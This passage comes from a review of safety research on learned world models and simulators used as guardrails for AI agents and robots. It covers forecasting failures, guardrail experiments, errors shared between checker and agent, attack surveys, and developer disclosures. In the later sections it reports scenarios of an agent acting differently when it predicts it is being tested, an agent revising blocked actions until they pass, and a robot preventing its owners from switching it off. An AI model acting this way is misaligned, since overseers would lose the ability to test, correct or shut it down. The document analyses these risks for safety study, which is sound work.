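Imgrund and colleagues tested two text world models, Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. They had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven sources of difficulty, and ran them in a sandbox. The two models then predicted what each script would do within 30 seconds. The table shows the share of scripts whose output they predicted exactly.

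| Source of difficulty | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the network, devices or current time | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| Depends on chance or the order of events | 31% | 9% |
| Depends on the software version | 41% | 9% |
| Heavy computation | 48% | 31% |
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions hidden in the script's text | 96% | 55% |

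The paper's headline figure, a failure rate of up to 95%, comes from the first row. An exact match is a strict test, because no model could predict the precise time a script will print, and a wrong time is usually harmless. The experiment shows that the forecasts are unreliable, but not how often this would lead to harm, because it did not connect the models to a working agent and count the dangerous commands they let through.

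The models did better at predicting the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program finished without an error. Qwen-AgentWorld was right for 91% of the scripts and Code World Model for 77%. However, 612 of the 700 scripts finished without an error, so a guardrail that always predicted this would have been right 87% of the time. On the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld was right 49% of the time and Code World Model 1%. Like the robot simulators, these models are biased towards predicting success.

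When Imgrund and colleagues extended the time limit to an hour, both models underestimated running times in 95% of cases. They often predicted less than a second for scripts that ran for tens of minutes. Training cannot remove this problem completely, because Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will finish. Better training could help with other weaknesses, such as errors caused by misleading names.

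The guardrail can also create a privacy risk. It needs a history of the agent's actions, so a password deleted from the real machine may remain in the world model's records.

Imgrund and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Tell the model more about the real machine, including its software versions and present load.
- Look up the time and generate any random numbers in advance, then use the same values in the forecast and the real run.
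- Forecast the same command several times and treat disagreement as a warning.
- Limit the time, memory and text that any command or forecast can use.

One recommendation is to treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted. Resource limits are the most dependable of the measures for doing this, because they work even when the world model's forecast is wrong. But they can also stop a legitimate job halfway and leave the machine in an unexpected state.

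### From a forecast to a safer action

A correct forecast helps only if the agent or the guardrail responds to it properly. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) study three steps separately: bringing forecasts into the decision, making them, and acting on them.

For the first step, they compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast, and agents whose actions had to pass a guardrail's check. When the guardrail blocked an action, the agent proposed another, and the guardrail checked that too. The table shows results on office-style digital tasks. The safety score, out of 100, measures whether the agent kept to limits on its use of tools, files and information.

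| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, required check | Completion, no forecast | Completion, required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The required check improved safety for all four agents, though two of them completed noticeably less work. Optional forecasts had little consistent effect, partly because the agents requested them in fewer than half of the tasks.

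The results were worse on simulated household tasks. With the required check, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. The check also made the agents process about six times as much text on the digital tasks and three times as much on the household ones.

To study the second step, Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on recorded tasks. Some had high overall accuracy but missed many risky actions. This can happen whenever risk is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model flags only 10 of them, with no false alarms, it is 96% accurate but misses 80% of the risks. Several models also missed more risks when forecasting further ahead.

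For the third step, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts that the Qwen agent received. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. They take this as evidence that the agent was not really using the forecast's content. That conclusion is too broad for this test, because the agent lost only the explanation of what to fix, while the guardrail still had the original risk judgment and could block the same actions.

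They also reversed the risk judgments, so that the guardrail blocked actions it had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as dangerous. Task completion fell to 13.7, while the safety score rose to 90.1 because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules.

The most informative version replaced the forecast with a real test, running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checking the result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, so better prediction of the next step would have made little difference here. The remaining violations came later in the task or fell outside what the checks covered. In some recorded runs, agents given optional forecasts also treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and stopped verifying the facts themselves. The paper's main recommendation is to test forecasts over longer periods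 and to measure whether they change decisions for the right reasons.

### When the simulator shares the system's errors

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The chance that both miss a danger is

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(simulator misses, given that the agent misses)

Suppose the agent and the simulator each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the simulator misses 80% of the dangerous actions that the agent misses, 8% get past both, and the check adds very little. Measuring the simulator's average accuracy would not distinguish the two cases.

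In the extreme case, an agent checks its plans with the same world model it used to make them. The block-pushing robot would approve plan B a second time, because its model still would not account for the slick table. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. Scores from a robot's own model take the fewest resources to obtain, but the model also gives high scores to failures it does not detect. More generally, they find that the methods become less trustworthy as they become faster, easier to consult and need fewer resources.

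Separate models can also share errors, so using a different model does not guarantee an independent check. If two companies train on similar recordings, most of which show successful attempts, both models may underestimate the risk of the same failures. In most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same language model acted as agent and forecaster. When they gave the Qwen agent forecasts from Gemini or DeepSeek instead, the required check raised its safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points respectively, compared with 8.3 points with its own forecasts. These average scores do not show whether the models missed the same dangers.

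Some evidence suggests that a simulator can evaluate policies without learning from them first. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a simulator on recordings of a robot playing with objects by itself. The simulator's predictions for a range of other policies had a correlation of 0.88 with their real success rates. Testing on new policies matters because a simulator tuned on familiar ones may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out.

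According to Wan and colleagues, a simulator's errors tend to average out when a tester compares policies that had no access to its scores. The errors no longer tend to average out if a policy trains on the scores or an agent keeps revising a blocked action until it passes. The high correlations from robot tests therefore only weakly support using the same simulators as run-time guardrails.

The Veo evaluation used a policy, a video model, an image editor and a language model for selecting hazardous scenes, all made by Google DeepMind. The ordinary test scenes also resembled the training data of both the policy and the video model. The independent evidence came from the real trials and the people who scored the videos.

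### The case for using simulators anyway

Real tests are slow, and some are too dangerous to run. Ma and colleagues cite a robotics project in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. Nobody would put a person's hand beside a moving gripper thousands of times to measure how often the robot touches it. Without a simulator, even an imperfect one, hazards like this are often tested with a few staged examples or not at all.

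A simulator can help find problems even if it is not independent or highly accurate. If it shows a robot closing a laptop on a pair of scissors, an engineer can repeat the scene with props to check whether the problem is real. Checking a false alarm takes some time. A simulated success deserves less trust, since nobody is likely to investigate it. This is a reason to use simulators to choose which real tests to run, and to include a random sample of the apparent successes to estimate how many failures the simulator misses.

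The case for learned simulators is weaker for software, because a computer can often run the actual command in a disposable copy of the system. That takes time and computing power, but it produces the program's real output. A learned simulator is more useful when a command affects something that engineers can't copy, such as another company's server or a payment to a stranger. However, Imgrund and colleagues found the forecasts least accurate for scripts that depended on the outside world.

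## Surveys of the field and what developers disclose

Most of the safety research covered in recent surveys of world models and robots is about how predictions go wrong or how an attacker could corrupt them, and much less is about an agent's goals. General reviews of AI safety cover goals more, but they mostly concern language models.

### Tracing an accident to its source

Wang and colleagues wrote the most detailed survey of world-model safety. They searched for work available up to September 2026, combining terms such as "world model" and "latent dynamics" with terms such as "safety", "attack" and "monitoring". They kept studies that tested a learned predictor or measured its effect on decisions. They also kept studies of neighbouring components that could pass on its errors, and benchmarks and methods that help to interpret the results. The survey cites 163 works. (Wang, Deng and colleagues'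 separate survey of how developers build world models happens to cover 163 papers too.)

This number is the length of a reading list and does not measure the size of the field. Wang and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, and they did not report how many papers their searches found or how many they rejected. At least three papers are listed twice. Many entries come from neighbouring fields, so Wang and colleagues label each result by how directly it concerns a world model. They conclude that direct safety evidence is much sparser than related evidence from reinforcement learning, control and robotics.

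They divide the work of a world-model system into six stages to explain how an error becomes an accident. The last column applies these stages to the block-pushing robot.

| Stage | What the system does | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | Collects training data and sensor readings | The training data contain no slick tables |
| State and memory | Describes the present situation | The latent state loses the glass when a box hides it |
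| Dynamics and imagination | Predicts the results of each plan | The model predicts that the glass will slide, but it would tip over |
| Evaluation and planning | Scores the plans and picks one | The cost function has no term for the glass |
| Action and control | Moves the arm | A motor responds late and pushes the block too far |
| Feedback and update | Records the result and learns from it | The log marks a run that broke the glass as a success |

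Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. On the slick table, the model predicted too short a push and the planner then ranked the plans wrongly, but missing training data caused both errors, so the failure counts once, under data. Someone who saw only a broken glass could not apply this rule, because a fault at any of several stages could have broken it. The survey leaves the cause unresolved in such cases.

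The survey also turns the idea of a decision-critical error into a test. Let G(M) be a list of safety-relevant facts about the candidate plans according to model M, such as which plans are feasible and which is safest. Comparing a reference model M with an altered or updated model M′ gives

DCE = 1 if G(M) ≠ G(M′), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the block must stay at least 1.5 cm away from a glass at (3, 0). Plan D pushes the block up and then twice to the right. The model predicts that each push moves the block 2 cm, so it should pass 2 cm from the glass. If the upward push moves it 1.8 cm, the plan is still safe and the test returns 0. If the push moves it only 1.2 cm, the plan is unsafe and the test returns 1.

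Taken literally, the definition is stricter than this. Wang and colleagues include the smallest predicted safety margin among the facts to compare, and even the harmless error shrinks that margin from 2 cm to 1.8 cm. Testers would have to decide beforehand how large a change counts.

Wang and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of plans through both the learned model and an independent simulator or controlled testbed, then reporting how often the model wrongly predicted that a plan was safe. This requires a trustworthy reference for comparison, which nobody has for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The experiments by Tian and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues made similar comparisons for task success, but not for safety.

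### Where the evidence is thin

Many studies show a failure in a model's predictions or plans, but fewer trace how it affects the robot's actions and later updates. None of the evaluation methods and benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined covers all these stages under one definition of a hazard. Combining separate studies does not fill this gap, because they use different robots, tasks and hazards.

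Wang and colleagues find that the largest gap in operational evidence concerns updates. Retraining a model can change its latent states, uncertainty estimates and ranking of plans all at once. Suppose an alarm sounds when two copies of a model disagree by more than 0.5, and retraining halves every disagreement. A situation that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.4 and sets off no alarm, even if it is just as dangerous. Benchmarks rarely test a series of updates, or whether engineers can restore an earlier version when part of the system has failed.

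The evidence on robots working around people is also limited. Some of the surveyed work concerns groups of robots, and its guarantees assume particular rules of motion and information about nearby robots. People may not behave as those guarantees require.

Estimating how often rare accidents happen takes far more testing than most studies provide. If a robot completes 300 independent runs without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot making 1,000 similar runs a day would average about ten collisions daily.

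### Surveys of attacks

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers relevant to AI that acts in the physical world. Many come from research on image classifiers and language models, so the total does not show how much work exists on robots. The survey is organised around the idea that each new capability gives attackers another target. An attacker can fool a face-recognition lock only through its camera, but could also mislead a museum guide robot through conversation or a self-driving car through its route planning.

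The survey's summary table lists 13 threats. Eleven are attacks, such as altered images, hidden triggers and poisoned memories. The other two, misuse of tools and cascading failures, could also happen without an attacker. Cascading failures include "alignment drift", in which an agent becomes less aligned as it changes itself.

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, describes five kinds of attacker. They range from someone who knows every weight in the system to someone who can only tamper with its sensors. Parmar argues that a single altered observation could do lasting damage, because a world model carries its latent state forward while a system without memory starts afresh with each observation. To measure this, Parmar defines a ratio for each step k:

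A_k = (the world model's error k steps after the disturbance) / (the error of a memoryless system disturbed at step k)

Parmar defines the damage as persistent if this ratio stays far above 1 after the first step. Parmar tested the idea on a small recurrent network with random weights, averaging over 200 trials. The ratio was 2.26 at step 1, 1.01 at step 2 and 0.021 at step 5, when the remaining error was about 2% of what a fresh disturbance caused in the memoryless system. The total reward fell by less than 0.2%.

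Parmar treats this as support for a new class of threat, but the result does not meet the paper's own definition of persistence. The network also had random weights, so it had learned nothing about any environment. In a further check, Parmar fed artificial images to a Dreamer model saved for debugging and found a ratio of 0.026 at the first step. The attacks on trained models by Bhosikar and colleagues and by Rathbun and colleagues are much stronger evidence that manipulation can change what a planner does.

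Parmar also argues that a detailed simulation of the future may look more authoritative to human supervisors than a simple warning light, and that people tend to base their trust on a system's average performance. After a hundred accurate forecasts, a supervisor may therefore trust the next one too much, even in a situation unlike any the model was trained on.

### How the surveys treat goals

Parmar also discusses agents' goals, but without an experiment. The main argument is that an agent with a world model could deceive its testers by predicting whether it is being tested, behaving well when it thinks a test is likely, and pursuing another goal when it thinks a test is unlikely. A more accurate world model would make the agent better at telling whether it is being tested.

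To deceive its evaluators, an agent must be able to represent them and act on that knowledge, and it must have a goal that deception would serve. Parmar writes that frontier world models increasingly meet these conditions. The published JEPA planners do not appear to meet them. LeWorldModel represents simulated blocks and rooms, and its goal is an image that the user supplies. The ability to recognise a test is currently better documented in language models.

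In Wang and colleagues' six stages, goals belong to evaluation and planning, where designers may have left a hazard out of the cost function. That describes a missing guardrail well, and it would also fit Byrnes's robot that secures its own power supply, since the robot's data and predictions could all be correct. But finding the right stage would not tell an engineer what to write in the cost function, which is the problem Byrnes wants to solve. General work on world models covers safety even less. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* discusses safety, transparency and sustainability together in about two pages.

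Surveys of published experiments will tend to favour problems that researchers can already test. Researchers can measure how often an attack on an existing model succeeds, but the most worrying goals belong to agents that nobody has built. This imbalance therefore does not show that researchers consider goals unimportant.

Reviews of AI safety as a whole have a different bias. Arb Research publishes an annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety, and the 2025 edition has about 800 links. Its reviewers, who are not specialists in most of the topics, spent about two hours on each entry. They included guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and brain-like AGI but left out security. The review's balance of topics is therefore not directly comparable to that of Li and colleagues' survey.

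Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a trained model's outputs until it behaves well. In Arb's review, the case for this work starts from the assumption that language models might scale to AGI. A smaller entry in the review covers the opposite possibility, that later AI will run on a very different kind of computing system, where probes and similar tools may not work.

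The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its section on verification lists "verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment" as one route to safety by design, but describes such methods as currently impractical for frontier systems. Its section on control suggests using a Scientist AI to block an agent's dangerous actions. Both proposals use a model to check an agent, and neither addresses the goals of an agent that plans with a model.

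The Consensus also argues that AI is hardest to control when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is a reason to worry less about today's robots. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive. By the same reasoning, a planner that pushes blocks is a low priority, while the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would be among the highest.

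### Byrnes's case for preparing early

Byrnes thinks safety research on brain-like, model-based agents is far more under-resourced than safety research on language models. He argues that nobody knows which algorithm will produce AGI, so different researchers should prepare for different ones. He expects language models to level off before they reach AGI as he defines it, but his case for working on brain-like agents doesn't require certainty about that.

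Byrnes also has a practical reason for writing before such agents exist. He imagines developers whose brain-like agent is becoming too capable for them to keep adjusting its reward function by trial and error. If they notice in time, they may look for a published reward function and training environment that would work for a more capable agent. Byrnes wants them to find clear explanations and workable ideas in the literature. He wrote his introductory series, recently revised in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, to bring non-experts to the open problems.

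Byrnes doubts that companies will ever have an immediate commercial reason to do the most important part of this work. A company could have a successful product and little warning that trial and error was about to fail.

The plan has obvious weak points, since it requires developers to recognise the danger, consult the literature and trust what they find. The literature must also suit an algorithm that nobody has invented, and Byrnes has severe doubts about both of his own proposals for it. He would also count a proof that no solution exists as progress, since developers would at least know not to rely on finding one.

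Counts of staff and papers are limited evidence of whether he is right. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of organisations and full-time staff in AI safety, but includes only organisations its author could find, and one commenter thought it had missed dozens. Readers also can't tell from an organisation's name whether its staff study language models, planners or both.

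Paper counts can also miss important work. Byrnes's introductory series began as 15 blog posts in 2022. In 2025 he posted it to a preprint server as a 200-page document, partly because people had told him they wanted to cite it but could not put forum posts in a bibliography. A search limited to papers would have missed the series for its first three years.

Neither kind of count measures whether the work helps. Byrnes writes that practically everyone in the field thinks many of the other projects would make things worse if they succeeded. So doubling the number of researchers would be good news only to someone who thought the new projects were useful.

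### What developers publish

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba, Tencent, World Labs, AMI Labs and Odyssey among the leading developers of world models. According to the brief, some companies release datasets and simulation tools, and open model weights and training recipes are also available. Open weights allow outsiders to run their own tests, as Rathbun and colleagues did when they attacked Nvidia's Cosmos 3.

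Developers also disclose what their systems do badly, as Google DeepMind does for Genie 4. This helps people decide whether to use Genie for a game or a demonstration. A robotics company would need different information, such as how often a robot trained in Genie's simulated worlds would hit a person.

The Gemini Robotics Team's report on its Veo simulator gives a detailed evaluation but omits such figures for hazardous scenes. AMI Labs' public statement of its aims is even less specific.

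Staff lists are another form of public evidence. Arb Research's review lists many of the safety researchers at Google DeepMind, including Tom Everitt, who studied reward tampering, and Jonathan Richens, who helped prove that competent agents contain world models. So the company has people who understand the risks of planning agents, but the list does not show whether they examined Genie before its release or could have delayed it. The same review lists several safety teams at OpenAI but no public alignment agenda.

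Arb Research used only public information and acknowledges that this makes its account inaccurate by an unknown amount. A company may run careful tests and keep the results private, or publish a safety policy that its engineers ignore. A young company's lack of a public policy is weak evidence about what its staff do.

Secrecy matters most when a customer depends on the developer's simulator to check the developer's product. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs a simulator to test situations too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. The vendor's simulator is often the most useful because it contains private details about the shuttle's sensors and known failures. But if the agency uses it, the agency may be unable to tell a reliable shuttle from one that does well only in the situations the vendor chose. Zhang and colleagues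 want outsiders to define the test conditions and run the tests, and they want agencies to be able to inspect the simulator.

### Benchmarks, dual use and current rules

According to a brief by Zhang and colleagues, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical use. VBench, for example, measures whether a video looks good, matches its prompt and moves smoothly, but not whether it obeys physical laws. Newer benchmarks such as VideoPhy do test physical common sense, but a model can score well on them and still reason poorly about physics. Zhang and colleagues ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared evaluation methods, and recommend that regulators continue to require rigorous field tests until those methods exist.

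Current rules on AI-generated content and AI agents cover what a system produces and what it may do. Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators must also ask whether a simulated world is accurate enough for its purpose. They describe a car trained in a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. The car learns to drive too fast but passes its test because the test uses the same model. Vehicle safety rules would still apply to the finished car, but content rules would not catch the simulator's error.

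The brief recommends basing rules on how people use a system rather than on its type. An artist can judge a world model by how its pictures look, whereas a city planning a bridge needs correct physics. The boundaries between types are also blurring, so a company could avoid rules that applied only to "simulators" or "planners".

Another proposal is a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. Investigators could use it to reconstruct an accident, though with a latent world model they would also need a reliable way to interpret the inferred state. Wang and colleagues propose a fuller record that includes the predicted results of alternative plans and how the planner ranked those plans. If a robot broke a glass, this could show whether the robot failed to predict the breakage or predicted it but did not penalize it, two faults that would need different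 remedies.

World models also have military uses. A model built to guide aid through a disaster zone could also guide a weapon there. By making drones and robots cheaper and more adaptable, world models could give poorer armed groups or states abilities that once required large budgets. An attacker could also misdirect a strike by corrupting a military robot's picture of its surroundings. In a crisis, neither side may know when people take over decisions from the other side's machines, so either could more easily mistake a movement for an attack.

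In their brief, Zhang and colleagues note that US export controls have focused on computing hardware and, briefly, model weights. A country's advantage in world models may depend at least as much on recordings of robots at work, which those controls do not cover. They urge the United States to lead early in both development and governance, but warn that moving fast with unreliable systems would create new vulnerabilities.

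One of the brief's authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs World Labs, and the Stanford institute that published the brief has received money from Nvidia and Google. The authors disclose these ties and say they kept full control of their conclusions. Companies in the field could still benefit from the public data and simulators that the brief recommends governments fund.

It discusses risks including bad simulations, surveillance, unclear liability, concentrated control and military escalation, but not the risk of an agent that predicts the world accurately and pursues the wrong goal. Better benchmarks and independent tests of a simulator's physics would not reveal that Byrnes's robot was planning to stop its owners from switching it off.
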